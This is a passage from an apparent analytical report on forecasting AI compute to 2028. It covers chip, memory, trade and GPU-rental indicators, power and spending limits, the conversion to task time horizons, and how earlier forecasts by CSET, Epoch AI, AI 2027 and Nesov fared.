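A ten-year forecast should include all three loops, along with the revenue that pays for more chips as AI improves. Davidson and colleagues describe a gradual case, in which software and chip design can't sustain acceleration but factories eventually do, and another in which software rapidly improves about a thousandfold and is then limited by hardware. These cases would look very different in 2030, so separate scenarios are more useful than one average growth rate.

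## Choosing and reading the indicators

The table lists the figures on chips and data centres that are most useful for updating a forecast, starting with those that move earliest. The leads are estimates based on the production lags in earlier sections and assume that chips start running about a quarter after sale.

| Indicator | Publisher and frequency | Lead over installed compute | Main defect |
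| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Equipment orders | ASML and other makers, quarterly; SEMI, monthly for subscribers | About 2.5 years for logic, just over 1 for packaging | Most public totals count deliveries, which can come a year after the order |
| Factory capex guidance | TSMC and memory makers, quarterly | 2–3 years | Rises with equipment prices; covers phone and PC chips too |
| Purchase commitments and prepayments | Nvidia and other chip designers, quarterly | 6–18 months | Longer contracts look like higher demand |
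| TSMC's revenue | TSMC, around the 10th of each month | About 5 months | Mixes AI with phones; reported in Taiwan dollars |
| Korean exports | Trade ministry, 1st of each month | About 5 months | Memory prices hide changes in volume |
| Memory contract prices | TrendForce, monthly | About 5 months | Ordinary memory only, not HBM |
| Taiwanese exports | Finance ministry, monthly | 1–5 months | Combine loose chips with finished servers |
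| World chip sales | WSTS and SIA, monthly | 3–5 months | Dominated by memory prices in 2026 |
| US server imports | Census Bureau, monthly | 1–3 months | Miss servers assembled in the US or installed abroad |
| Data centres in operation | Epoch AI, updated continually | None | Cover about half of world AI compute |
| GPU rental prices | Silicon Data, Ornn, Platts; daily | None | Cover a small part of the market |

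The early indicators are less specific to AI. A lithography machine ordered today may end up making phone chips, while a server imported into the US will almost certainly be running within months.

### Purchase commitments

A purchase commitment is a contract to buy set amounts from a supplier in the future. Nvidia and other US-listed chip designers report their total commitments in their quarterly accounts. The total covers wafers, memory and packaging for chips they haven't sold yet, so it tends to rise before their revenue does.

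A company's total purchase commitments depend on how much it buys each month and how far ahead it has signed. Suppose commitments rise from $50 billion to $80 billion while the average contract lengthens from six months to nine. The total rises 60 percent, but monthly purchases rise only 7 percent, from $8.3 billion to $8.9 billion. Companies sign further ahead when they fear a shortage, so contract length and monthly purchases often change together.

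Buyers can sometimes cancel or postpone a commitment for a fee. A prepayment is stronger evidence because the buyer has already handed over the money. It also appears in two sets of accounts, as an asset for the buyer and a liability for the supplier, which makes it easier to check.

Báo Mới's *Thị trường chip toàn cầu* (2026) reports that many people in the industry credit long-term agreements, mainly for GPUs and memory, with keeping the market stable. But these agreements could also delay signs of weak demand, because a buyer with a five-year contract will keep taking deliveries for a while after its own demand falls. Unsold stock would show the weakness sooner. If a chip designer's purchase commitments and inventory both rise while its sales stall, it has probably ordered too much.

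### Memory prices and Korean exports

Memory makers sell most of their DRAM at contract prices, which they renegotiate with large buyers every month or quarter. *韓 11월 수출 1216억달러 '역대 최대'…반도체가 절반 넘었다* (박, 2026) reports that the contract price of a 16-gigabit DDR5 chip, a standard part in PCs and servers, rose from $45 in July 2026 to $50 in October and $51 in November. November's 2 percent rise was half of October's, and the price of a common flash chip fell 8 percent. Some DRAM prices had already risen more than 600 percent in 2025, according to CNAS, so the shortage still looks severe, but it appears to be worsening more slowly.

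Memory prices can fall because factories are producing more or because customers want less. More production would raise the forecast for compute, and weaker demand would lower it. To tell which is happening, a forecaster needs some idea of how much memory is shipping.

South Korea's trade figures are useful because they come out on the first day of the following month. Chip exports reached a record $62.98 billion in November, 265 percent more than a year earlier, according to The Straits Times' *South Korea November exports double to record on chip boom* (2026). Soha's *Không phải Mỹ hay Trung Quốc* (2026) notes that the figures don't show how much of the increase came from prices, volume or a change in the products sold.

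Dividing the value of exports by the contract price gives a rough estimate of the change in volume. Between September, the previous record month, and November, chip exports rose 4.4 percent, but the DDR5 price rose 6.3 percent. If all Korean chips had followed that price, the volume shipped would have fallen by nearly 2 percent. Volume may instead have risen slightly, since flash became cheaper and HBM sells under separate contracts. November's record exports are therefore weak evidence that Korea shipped more memory.

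Demand for data-centre storage drives caused the 410 percent rise in Korea's exports of "computers", so the category name is misleading. Imports are also a useful indicator. Chipmaking equipment led their rise in November, which suggests more memory capacity in a year or two.

### World chip sales

World Semiconductor Trade Statistics (WSTS) collects sales figures from chipmakers, and the US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) publishes them every month. Sales in the third quarter of 2026 were $517.7 billion, 24 percent more than in the second, according to ПРАЙМ's *Мировые продажи полупроводников в III квартале выросли на 24%* (2026). September sales were $172.6 billion, 147 percent more than a year earlier.

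September's figure is exactly a third of the quarter's total because the monthly series is a three-month average. If sales suddenly dropped by 30 percent, the published figure would fall by only about 10 percent in the first month.

On 1 December WSTS raised its forecasts, which Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026) breaks down by product (in billions of dollars):

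| | 2025 | 2026 forecast | 2027 forecast |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Memory | 230 | 1,023 | 1,535 |
| Logic | 300 | 465 | 691 |
| All chips | 796 | 1,803 | 2,599 |

Memory accounts for 79 percent of the growth in 2026, and WSTS gives higher prices as one of the two main reasons. The quantity of silicon grew far less than sales. SEMI (2026) reports that wafer makers shipped 13.4 percent more silicon by area in the third quarter than a year earlier, so sales per square inch more than doubled. Part of that increase came from a shift towards AI chips, which sell for much more per square inch than most others. Wafers also take months to become finished chips, so the sales and wafer figures don't cover exactly the same products. Even so, a 147 percent rise in sales doesn't mean anything close to 147 percent more chips.

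The logic row is the better guide to AI compute because it leaves out the memory boom, though its 55 percent growth in 2026 also includes phone and PC processors.

The forecasts themselves deserve little weight, because an industry that misjudged the current year so badly can't reliably predict the next one. In April the SIA still expected 2026 sales of roughly $1 trillion, according to Evertiq's *Global semiconductor sales increase substantially in February* (2026). WSTS forecast about $1.5 trillion in June, according to Huang's *AI supercycle could drive semiconductor market beyond US$2 trillion by 2030* (2026), and its December forecast is $1.8 trillion.

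### Servers in the trade and GDP figures

US import data show servers arriving shortly before they go into data centres. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) found that server imports in the first nine months of 2025 were worth almost twice as much as a year earlier. Many came from Mexico and Vietnam, where assemblers build servers with chips made in Taiwan, so a forecaster who tracked only imports from Taiwan would have missed them. If assemblers move more of this work to the United States, server imports could fall while installed compute keeps rising.

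The US national accounts count servers as investment in "computers and peripheral equipment", which grew at annualised rates of 104, 62 and 46 percent in the first three quarters of 2025. An annualised rate is the growth that would result if a quarter's pace continued for a whole year. Actual growth was about 20 percent in the first quarter and 48 percent over all three quarters.

The effect on GDP is much smaller than the effect on investment because GDP counts only what a country produces:

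GDP = consumption + investment + government spending + exports − imports

If a company spends $5 billion on a US data centre, including $4 billion on imported servers, investment rises by $5 billion and imports by $4 billion, so GDP rises by $1 billion. Subtracting imports removes the foreign production included in the investment figure.

After subtracting imports, Carpinelli and colleagues attribute about 20 percent of US growth in those nine months to technology investment. They report that the research firm Evercore ISI got a similar result for the first half of the year, but would have put the share at 70 percent without subtracting imports. Much of the public argument over whether AI was sustaining the US economy depended on whether analysts subtracted imports.

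A compute forecaster should use the figure for total investment because it includes imported servers, which run as well as domestic ones. But statisticians may record some AI servers as supplies that a business uses up, which leaves them out of the figure, and they struggle to separate higher prices from better performance. The figure is also quarterly and covers all computers, so it works best as a late check on what companies have reported.

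### GPU rental prices

Rental prices show how scarce compute is now. Silicon Data and Ornn publish indexes for individual chips, and S&P Global Energy began daily Platts price assessments for four Nvidia chips in late 2026. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports, using Ornn figures compiled by the venture capital firm a16z, that H200 rents had risen 160 percent since January 2026, B200 rents 120 percent and H100 rents 35 percent. The H200 has the same arithmetic speed as the H100, so its larger rise probably reflects the value of its extra memory for running agents.

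Even the six-year-old A100 cost more to rent than it had in January. Old chips normally get cheaper to rent as better ones arrive. A B200 does as much arithmetic as 2.53 H100s, so if anyone could rent a B200 for $5 an hour, few customers would pay more than $2 for an H100. Rents on old chips can keep rising only if customers can't get enough new ones or the new ones are getting more expensive too. In late November a B200 rented for $9.52 an hour, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, an H100 could be worth up to $3.76 an hour.

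a16z also compared rents with straight-line depreciation over six years, under which a chip that rented for $6 when new would rent for $4 after two years. Every model a16z tracked was between 9 and 143 percent above its line.

Different indexes can give very different prices for the same chip. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that in mid-October, completed rentals of H100s averaged $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53. A forecaster who switched from completed rentals to advertised prices would see a false 29 percent rise. The advertised median came from only 36 listings. Completed rentals are the better measure, but neither series covers the private long-term contracts under which big labs get most of their compute.

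The length of the lease also affects the rental price. SMM's *H200 near-spot leased at 127,000, H100 five-year closed listing at 82,000* describes a batch of H200 servers in China that rented for 127,000 yuan a month each, with delivery in about 20 days. Similar servers on a five-year contract had been on offer for 111,000 yuan a month in September. Part of that 14 percent difference is normal, because the long contract also covers years when the chip will be old. A widening gap would suggest that customers are paying more to avoid waiting.

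Futures could eventually show what traders expect rents to be months ahead. CME Group (2026) planned to launch contracts based on Silicon Data's H100 and B200 indexes on 5 October, but The Information's *Wall Street’s GPU Futures Push Stalls at the CFTC* reported that CME would not have regulatory approval in time. In late October the CFTC was still considering more than 100 responses on how to treat such contracts, according to Srinivasan's *CFTC weighs approach to compute derivatives as AI economy expands* (2026).

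### Common errors

If a supplier's revenue rises 40 percent and its prices rise 15 percent, it has sold 22 percent more product (1.40 ÷ 1.15 = 1.22). Subtracting the percentages gives 25 percent, which is close enough here but badly wrong when prices change a lot. For example, WSTS expects memory revenue to rise 345 percent in 2026, to 4.45 times its 2025 level. If prices rose 250 percent, to 3.5 times their old level, volume would grow 27 percent, but subtraction would give 95 percent.

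Double ordering makes a backlog grow faster than demand. Suppose four cloud companies each need 100,000 chips, so suppliers hold orders for 400,000. A year later each company needs 125,000, but two of them are worried about shortages, and each places its full order with two suppliers. Orders rise 88 percent, to 750,000, though the companies need only 25 percent more chips. When supply improves and the two companies cancel their duplicates, orders fall by a third even though no company needs fewer chips. According to CNAS, chipmakers expanded in response to such orders after the pandemic and were left with excess capacity.

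Announced gigawatts are an even worse guide to compute in use. Stargate had about 1.2 GW running in late November 2026 out of 9 GW planned, so counting the full plan would overstate its compute in use more than sevenfold.

Adding up AI deals usually counts the same money several times. Suppose a lab signs a five-year, $65 billion contract for computing. The cloud company builds a $30 billion data centre to serve it and pays Nvidia $18 billion of that for chips and networking. Nvidia in turn pays TSMC and SK hynix $4 billion. These sums add up to $117 billion, but the only new asset is a $30 billion data centre. A forecaster should pick one layer, such as cloud capex for spending or chip sales for compute, and use the others only to check it.

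Measures of peak speed can also mislead. Epoch AI lists a GB300 rack at 1.5 times the 4-bit arithmetic speed of a GB200 rack, but both can move 576 terabytes a second to and from memory. When a rack serves a few users with short requests, memory speed limits how fast it generates answers, so the newer rack would be little or no faster. Real machines fall well short of both ratings. When Epoch fitted its model to benchmark runs, the machines reached 65 percent of their rated arithmetic speed and only 30 percent of their rated memory speed, partly because chips spend time exchanging data with each other.

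### When indicators disagree

The forecaster should first compare each indicator with the next layer of the supply chain. If cloud companies report 70 percent more capex but chipmakers sell only 30 percent more chips, the rest of the increase has gone into buildings, higher prices or deposits. The forecaster should then check which figures record money already paid, because completed sales and rents are stronger evidence than contracts, and contracts are stronger than spending plans. Share prices reflect what investors expect to earn, which can change even when compute use does not. When prices are moving quickly, counts of chips, wafers or megawatts are more reliable than dollar totals.

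Share prices alone could have misled a reader into thinking that demand for compute was weakening in autumn 2026. AI-related shares fell sharply over two weeks, and Nvidia lost 7.6 percent in a month. Shares in smaller cloud companies with large debts, such as CoreWeave and Nebius, were among those that fell most. But rents on every GPU in Ornn's data were higher than in January.

a16z had an interest in good news because it invests in AI companies, so its figures need a second source. In mid-October the price of completed H100 rentals was 4.6 percent higher than 30 days earlier, which is a much smaller rise but still in the same direction. Suppliers' figures were growing too. Focus Taiwan reports that TSMC expected fourth-quarter revenue to be 14 percent higher than in the third. SEMI (2026) put equipment sales in the third quarter 21 percent above the second. Those are dollar figures, but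 Google's TPU shipments, which Epoch AI estimates in chips, had also risen about 65 percent in a quarter.

Investors were worried that the companies that own the machines might not earn enough to repay their debts, which can happen even when every chip is in use. None of this suggests that customers wanted less compute. The right response was to leave the 2027 forecast unchanged and somewhat raise the probability of funding trouble in 2028 and 2029. A failed loan would have justified a larger change, but Elon Musk said around that time that SpaceX had secured $40 billion of debt to buy GPUs and expand its data centres.

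### An hour a month

Five checks are enough for most readers. The thresholds below are judgement calls, set high enough that ordinary monthly noise shouldn't trigger them.

| Check | How often | Change that should move the forecast |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Korean chip exports and the DDR5 contract price | Monthly | Price falls 10% or more in three months |
| TSMC's revenue, added up over three months | Monthly | Total misses the company's guidance by 5% or more |
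| H100 rents, completed rentals only | Monthly | Price falls by a quarter in three months |
| Epoch AI's list of large data centres | Monthly | Most sites due within a year slip by a quarter or more |
| TSMC's capex guidance; Nvidia's commitments and inventory | Quarterly | Guidance changes by 10%, or inventory grows much faster than sales |

Korea's export figures help show whether a drop in the DDR5 price comes from more supply or weaker demand. If the price falls 10 percent and the value of memory exports falls 2 percent, Korea has shipped about 9 percent more memory, and the forecast for chips over the next half-year should go up. If the value of exports falls 20 percent, Korea has shipped about 11 percent less, and demand is probably weakening.

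TSMC publishes its guidance in US dollars and its monthly revenue in Taiwan dollars, so a forecaster has to convert the monthly total before comparing the two. For the fourth quarter of 2026, the guidance was $52.3 billion to $54.3 billion. If revenue falls below that range, the forecast for chips coming into use about five months later should fall by a similar percentage, unless the shortfall came from phones.

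Lower rents, like lower memory prices, can result from growing supply or weakening demand. If several large sites have just opened, supply is catching up and the compute forecast can stay as it is. If few have opened, customers are probably cutting back, and the forecast for chip sales in the following year should come down.

Like the delay between selling a chip and running it, a three-month delay at every new site would reduce the compute running on any given date, in this case by about a fifth. If only some sites are delayed, the loss is proportionally smaller, and a company with spare room elsewhere can avoid part of it.

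A change in TSMC's capex takes two or three years to affect chip supply, and it changes supply by a smaller percentage than it changes the budget. Suppose TSMC plans to expand advanced capacity by 50 percent in a year, then raises that year's budget by 10 percent. If equipment prices stay the same, capacity grows by 55 percent instead, which makes the total only about 3 percent higher than planned. TSMC should give its capex guidance for 2027 in January, and it will be the most important number of the winter. Analysts expect $75 billion to $90 billion, so a figure below that range would be a reason to lower forecasts of chip supply for 2029.

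## A worked forecast to 2028, and how earlier forecasts fared

Epoch AI estimates that chipmakers had sold about 20 million H100e by the end of 2025, including 13.3 million in 2025 alone. The simplest forecast multiplies yearly sales by a fixed factor. A fast case uses 2.5, the growth rate Epoch AI has measured since 2024. A slow case uses 1.6, the growth rate if spending rose 23 percent a year and price-performance kept improving by 30 percent a year.

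| Million H100e | Fast case | Slow case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sold by end of 2025 | 20 | 20 |
| Sales in 2026 | 33 | 21 |
| Sales in 2027 | 83 | 34 |
| Sales in 2028 | 208 | 55 |
| Total by end of 2028 | about 345 | about 130 |

### A newer starting point

Sales figures for the first half of 2026 already narrow this range. *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* reports that the 8-bit compute of all chips ever sold rose 2.6-fold in the year to mid-2026. The total was about 12 million H100e in mid-2025, so it reached about 31 million a year later. That puts sales in the first half of 2026 at 11 million, about 2.1 times the 5.3 million of a year earlier. (All these inputs are rounded, so the growth rate could be off by 0.2 or 0.3.)

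If sales kept growing at 2.1 to 2.5 times a year, second-half sales would be 16 or 17 million, bringing the 2026 total to about 28 million. The slow case would require sales to fall in the second half, even though Google's TPU compute alone doubled in a quarter. Both cases should therefore use 28 million for 2026.

*The impending, inescapable deluge of artificial intelligence*, by Satariano, Mozur and colleagues, projects about 200 million chips by the end of 2028, taking 20 million as the current total and doubling it every nine months. But 20 million was the total at the end of 2025. By mid-2026 it was 31 million, and the same method would give over 300 million from that starting point. The nine-month doubling also describes quarterly sales, not the total.

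### Are there enough chips?

DIGITIMES expects the industry to ship 26 million high-end cloud accelerators in 2027, according to 聯合新聞網. On Epoch AI's figures, a Blackwell chip provides about 2.5 H100e, as did the average TPU that Broadcom shipped in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, 26 million physical chips would supply about 65 million H100e.

The fast case needs 83 million in 2027, or 3.2 per chip. That is possible, because the average would be 3.8 if a third of the chips belonged to the generation after Blackwell and that generation were another 2.5 times as fast. The slow case needs only 1.3 per chip, half of what chips already provide, so it would happen only if shipments fell well short of DIGITIMES's forecast.

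The conversion would be wrong if DIGITIMES counted dies instead of packages. Its figures imply at least ten accelerators per CoWoS wafer, which is about right for TSMC's largest current packages. If it had counted dies, each wafer would hold only about five two-die packages.

In 2028 the fast case becomes much harder. If chip shipments grow 50 percent, roughly in line with TSMC's advanced capacity, the industry would ship 39 million chips. They would have to average 5.3 H100e each, so nearly all would need to be newer than Blackwell. At 288 gigabytes each, they would need 11 billion gigabytes of HBM, 2.6 times SemiAnalysis's figure for 2026 demand. If DRAM supply grows 25 percent a year and HBM4 takes four times the wafer area of ordinary memory, HBM would use half of all DRAM capacity. Phones, PCs and servers would get no more ordinary memory than in 2026, when supply was already short.

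### Is there enough power?

Start with assumptions that favour the fast case. Chips sold in 2025 need 1.1 kW of facility power per H100e, and each year's chips need 1.4 times less than the last:

| Chips | Million H100e | kW each | Power |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sold by end of 2025 | 20 | 1.10 | 22 GW |
| Sold in 2026 | 33 | 0.79 | 26 GW |
| Sold in 2027 | 83 | 0.56 | 47 GW |
| Sold in 2028 | 208 | 0.40 | 83 GW |
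| Total | 345 | | about 180 GW |

The true figure is probably higher. Business Today's *Hidden AI cost* reports that Stanford's AI Index put AI data centres at 29.6 GW for 17.1 million H100e in late 2025. That is 1.7 kW per H100e, which is high because much of the fleet was old. Blackwell chips, which need about 1.1 kW per H100e, were still Nvidia's main product in 2026. If the existing fleet needs 30 GW and the efficiency gains start a year later, the fast case needs about 250 GW.

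Both figures look out of reach by 2028. In 2024 Epoch AI expected all US data centres, including those that don't run AI, to reach about 90 GW in 2030. In the fast case, the chips sold in 2028 alone would need 83 to 117 GW. US developers planned to add 12 GW in 2026, and even if the rest of the world planned as much, yearly additions would have to grow at least 3.5-fold in two years. Broadcom's programme of more than 20 GW for OpenAI and Anthropic, one of the largest announced, would cover about a tenth of what the fast case requires.

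A forecast based on spending gives a similar result. At $30 billion per gigawatt, adding 83 to 117 GW costs $2.5 to $3.5 trillion. Hyperscalers' capex rose 11 percent, from $140.6 billion in the last quarter of 2025 to $156.1 billion in the first quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). That is about 50 percent a year. If total AI capex grew at that rate from $1 trillion in 2026, it would reach $2.25 trillion in 2028, enough for 75 GW.

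### The revised range

The fast case therefore fails in 2028. It assumes that new power capacity grows 1.8 times a year (2.5 ÷ 1.4), and this is the input to change. Growth of 1.5 times a year matches the growth in hyperscalers' spending and in TSMC's advanced capacity. Multiplying it by the 1.4-fold gain in efficiency gives sales growth of 2.1 times a year, which is also the rate measured for early 2026. The low case still grows 1.6 times a year but starts from the new 2026 figure.

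| Million H100e | High case | Low case |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Sold by end of 2025 | 20 | 20 |
| Sales in 2026 | 28 | 28 |
| Sales in 2027 | 59 | 45 |
| Sales in 2028 | 123 | 72 |
| Total by end of 2028 | 230 | 165 |
| Running at end of 2028 | 190 | 143 |
| Power needed for all chips sold | about 175 GW | about 135 GW |

The high case is closer to an upper limit than a best guess, because it still needs almost 70 GW of new capacity in 2028. The low case assumes investors become more cautious but keep increasing their spending each year. In a funding crisis, sales might stay at 28 million a year, and the total would reach only 104 million.

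A uniform error in Epoch's chip counts would have little effect on the capability forecast, which depends on growth rates. If every count were 20 percent too low, correcting them would raise every total by a quarter but leave the growth rates the same.

### From compute to capability

Whitfill and colleagues' proportional rule uses the growth of a lab's own compute. Between the end of 2026 and the end of 2028, the world's total compute grows by a factor of 2.2 a year in the high case and 1.85 in the low case. In the low case, the lab keeps a constant share of that total, so its compute grows at the same rate. In the high case, the lab doubles its share over the two years, so its compute grows by a factor of 3.1 a year. The lab's compute could hardly grow faster than that for long, because if all five leading labs doubled the shares they had at the end of 2025, they would use three-quarters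 of the world's compute.

OpenAI's plans are consistent with the high case. Epoch AI cites outside forecasts that the company will have 5 to 6 GW at the end of 2026. If "low double-digit" gigawatts a year later means 12 GW, its power would grow 2.2-fold and its compute about 3-fold.

For the low case with the older seven-month trend, the rule gives a doubling time of

7 × ln 4 ÷ ln 1.85 = 15.8 months

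so time horizons double 1.5 times in two years and become about three times as long.

If algorithmic progress doesn't depend on compute, only part of the growth slows. In Whitfill's model, algorithms supply about 49 percent of the growth in horizons, so that part continues at its old pace. The table gives the growth in horizons over the two years:

| Compute and algorithms | Seven-month trend | Four-month trend |
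| --- | --- | --- |
| Low compute, algorithms slow too | 3x | 6x |
| High compute, algorithms slow too | 7x | 30x |
| Low compute, algorithms keep their pace | 5x | 20x |
| High compute, algorithms keep their pace | 9x | 43x |

The choice between the old and the recent trend changes the result most, by 1.9 doublings on average across the table, compared with 1.3 for the choice of compute case and 0.9 for the link between compute and algorithms. That link hardly matters if compute grows fast, but it makes a threefold difference in the low case with the recent trend. Knowing why horizons grew faster after 2023 would therefore narrow the capability forecast more than a better estimate of chip sales would.

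We can convert these multiples into hours by starting from Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. The two trends extend that to 32 or 68 hours by the end of the year. If algorithmic progress slows along with compute growth, the range for the end of 2028 is from about 93 hours, a little over two working weeks, to about 2,000 hours, a year of full-time work. Both are 50 percent horizons on tasks like METR's. The top of METR's interval for Opus 4.6 is 13 times the bottom, so the starting point is less certain than any of the three growth assumptions.

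### CSET's slowdown

Four earlier forecasts can be used to test the compute steps, but not the conversion of compute to capability. In 2022 CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, warned that the growth of training compute could not last long and might already be slowing. Its reasons were that training was expensive, AI chips were scarce, and very large models caused data congestion between processors.

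CSET noted that one of the largest models of 2020 had used 600,000 times as much compute as a noteworthy model of 2012, or growth of 5.3 times a year. Epoch AI finds that training compute for frontier language models has grown about 5 times a year since 2020 (interval 4 to 6). The warning of a slowdown looks better when compared with the rate OpenAI measured in 2018, a doubling every 3.4 months, or more than tenfold a year. Growth had fallen from that pace, but it didn't fall much further after 2020.

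The obstacles CSET identified were real, but it underestimated how much companies would pay to overcome them. Companies outbid phone makers for wafers and built systems of more than 100,000 chips that cost billions of dollars, as *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) describes. CSET also expected researchers to turn towards specialised systems such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, but the largest labs kept scaling general models.

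### Epoch's limits for 2030

In 2024 Epoch AI asked whether training runs could keep growing fourfold a year until 2030. It concluded that a run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible, about 10,000 times GPT-4's, and estimated the largest run that each constraint would allow:

| Constraint in 2030 | Largest run, FLOP | Position in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Power at one campus, 1–5 GW | 10²⁸ – 3 × 10²⁹ | Largest site has 1.04 GW of IT power; 2.3 GW due in 2028 |
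| Power across several sites, 2–45 GW | 2 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³⁰ | OpenAI expected to have 5–6 GW in all |
| Chips for training, 20–400 million H100e | 10²⁹ – 5 × 10³⁰ | About 48 million sold for all uses |
| Data | 6 × 10²⁸ – 2 × 10³² | Labs rely more on RL and generated text |
| Latency | 3 × 10³⁰ – 10³² | No known run is close |

The latency limit exists because each training step has to finish before the next begins. A lab can process more text in each step, but beyond a certain amount the extra text teaches the model little.

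Training compute seems to be on course. The largest run with a public estimate is Grok 4, which used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 2025, so reaching the target requires another 400-fold increase, or growth of 3 to 4 times a year. Labs rarely disclose their runs now, but the hardware for larger ones exists. The Abilene site could perform 6 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days at a third of its peak speed.

Epoch was less successful at ranking the limits. It expected power to limit AI first and chips second, but by late 2026 chips looked scarcer. It also underestimated how fast AI would get power. It assumed, based largely on utilities' plans and outside forecasts, that US data centres would grow 15 percent a year to 90 GW in 2030, and that other uses would take 60 GW, leaving about 30 GW for AI. AI data centres worldwide had reached 30 GW by the end of 2025. Epoch called its estimate conservative and said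 that cloud companies might give AI a larger share. Hardware efficiency also improved faster than Epoch assumed, by about 1.4-fold a year instead of 1.28-fold.

A later Epoch report, *AI in 2030*, again found that the bottlenecks could probably be overcome, according to Epoch AI's *Impact Report 2025*. Google DeepMind, which benefits from confidence in scaling, commissioned *AI in 2030*.

### AI 2027

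Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, with a compute forecast by Romeo Dean. Dean expected the world's AI compute to grow 2.25-fold a year, from about 10 million H100e in March 2025 to about 100 million in December 2027. On that path the total would have been 18 million at the end of 2025 and 28 million in mid-2026. Epoch's figures are 20 million and 31 million.

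The forecast was therefore about 10 percent low, well within the error of the chip counts. Dean assumed that each year chip production would be 1.65 times as large and chips 1.35 times as good. The assumption about chip quality probably caused most of the miss, because the move to Blackwell brought several years' usual improvement at once. The revised cases above put the total at 93 to 107 million at the end of 2027, so his forecast for that date still looks good. But it has only been tested during a boom, which is little evidence of how the method would do in a downturn.

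### A slowdown after 2028

Vladimir Nesov's 2025 essay *Slowdown After 2028* extrapolates from the largest training systems, whose compute grew about 3.55 times a year from 2022 to 2026 and whose cost grew 2.35 times a year. If cost kept growing at that rate, a system would cost $140 billion in 2028 and $770 billion in 2030. Nesov thought spending $770 billion would be impossible unless AI had become a transformative commercial success. Once spending stops growing, the largest system's compute can grow only as fast as price-performance, about 1.4 times a year. At that pace, the 2,000-fold growth he expected between 2022 and 2028 would take another 22 years to repeat.

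His near-term forecast was accurate. He expected Abilene to have 400,000 to 500,000 Blackwell chips in 2026, equal to 1.0 to 1.3 million H100e, and it had 1.02 million H100e in November. He estimated that it would cost $22 to $28 billion. At Epoch's usual $30 billion per gigawatt, it would cost about $36 billion, and that higher cost would bring the spending limit closer.

The slowdown can't be checked yet. One commenter thought chip production would keep growing even without a rise in investment, so compute would grow by a factor of 1.56 a year, which would shorten the 22 years to 17. Another expected any slowdown in compute to become obvious in AI progress only around 2031 or 2032, because labs take time to learn how to use the compute they have.

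Such forecasts are most likely to go wrong at the revenue step. The slowdown Edelman and Ho expected hadn't appeared by 2026 because sales of AI services grew so fast. If Anthropic's and OpenAI's revenue keeps growing at near its 2026 pace, Nesov's exception may apply and the slowdown would come later. Nesov also doubted that reinforcement learning would improve models far beyond mathematics and coding, and METR's November results partly support him.
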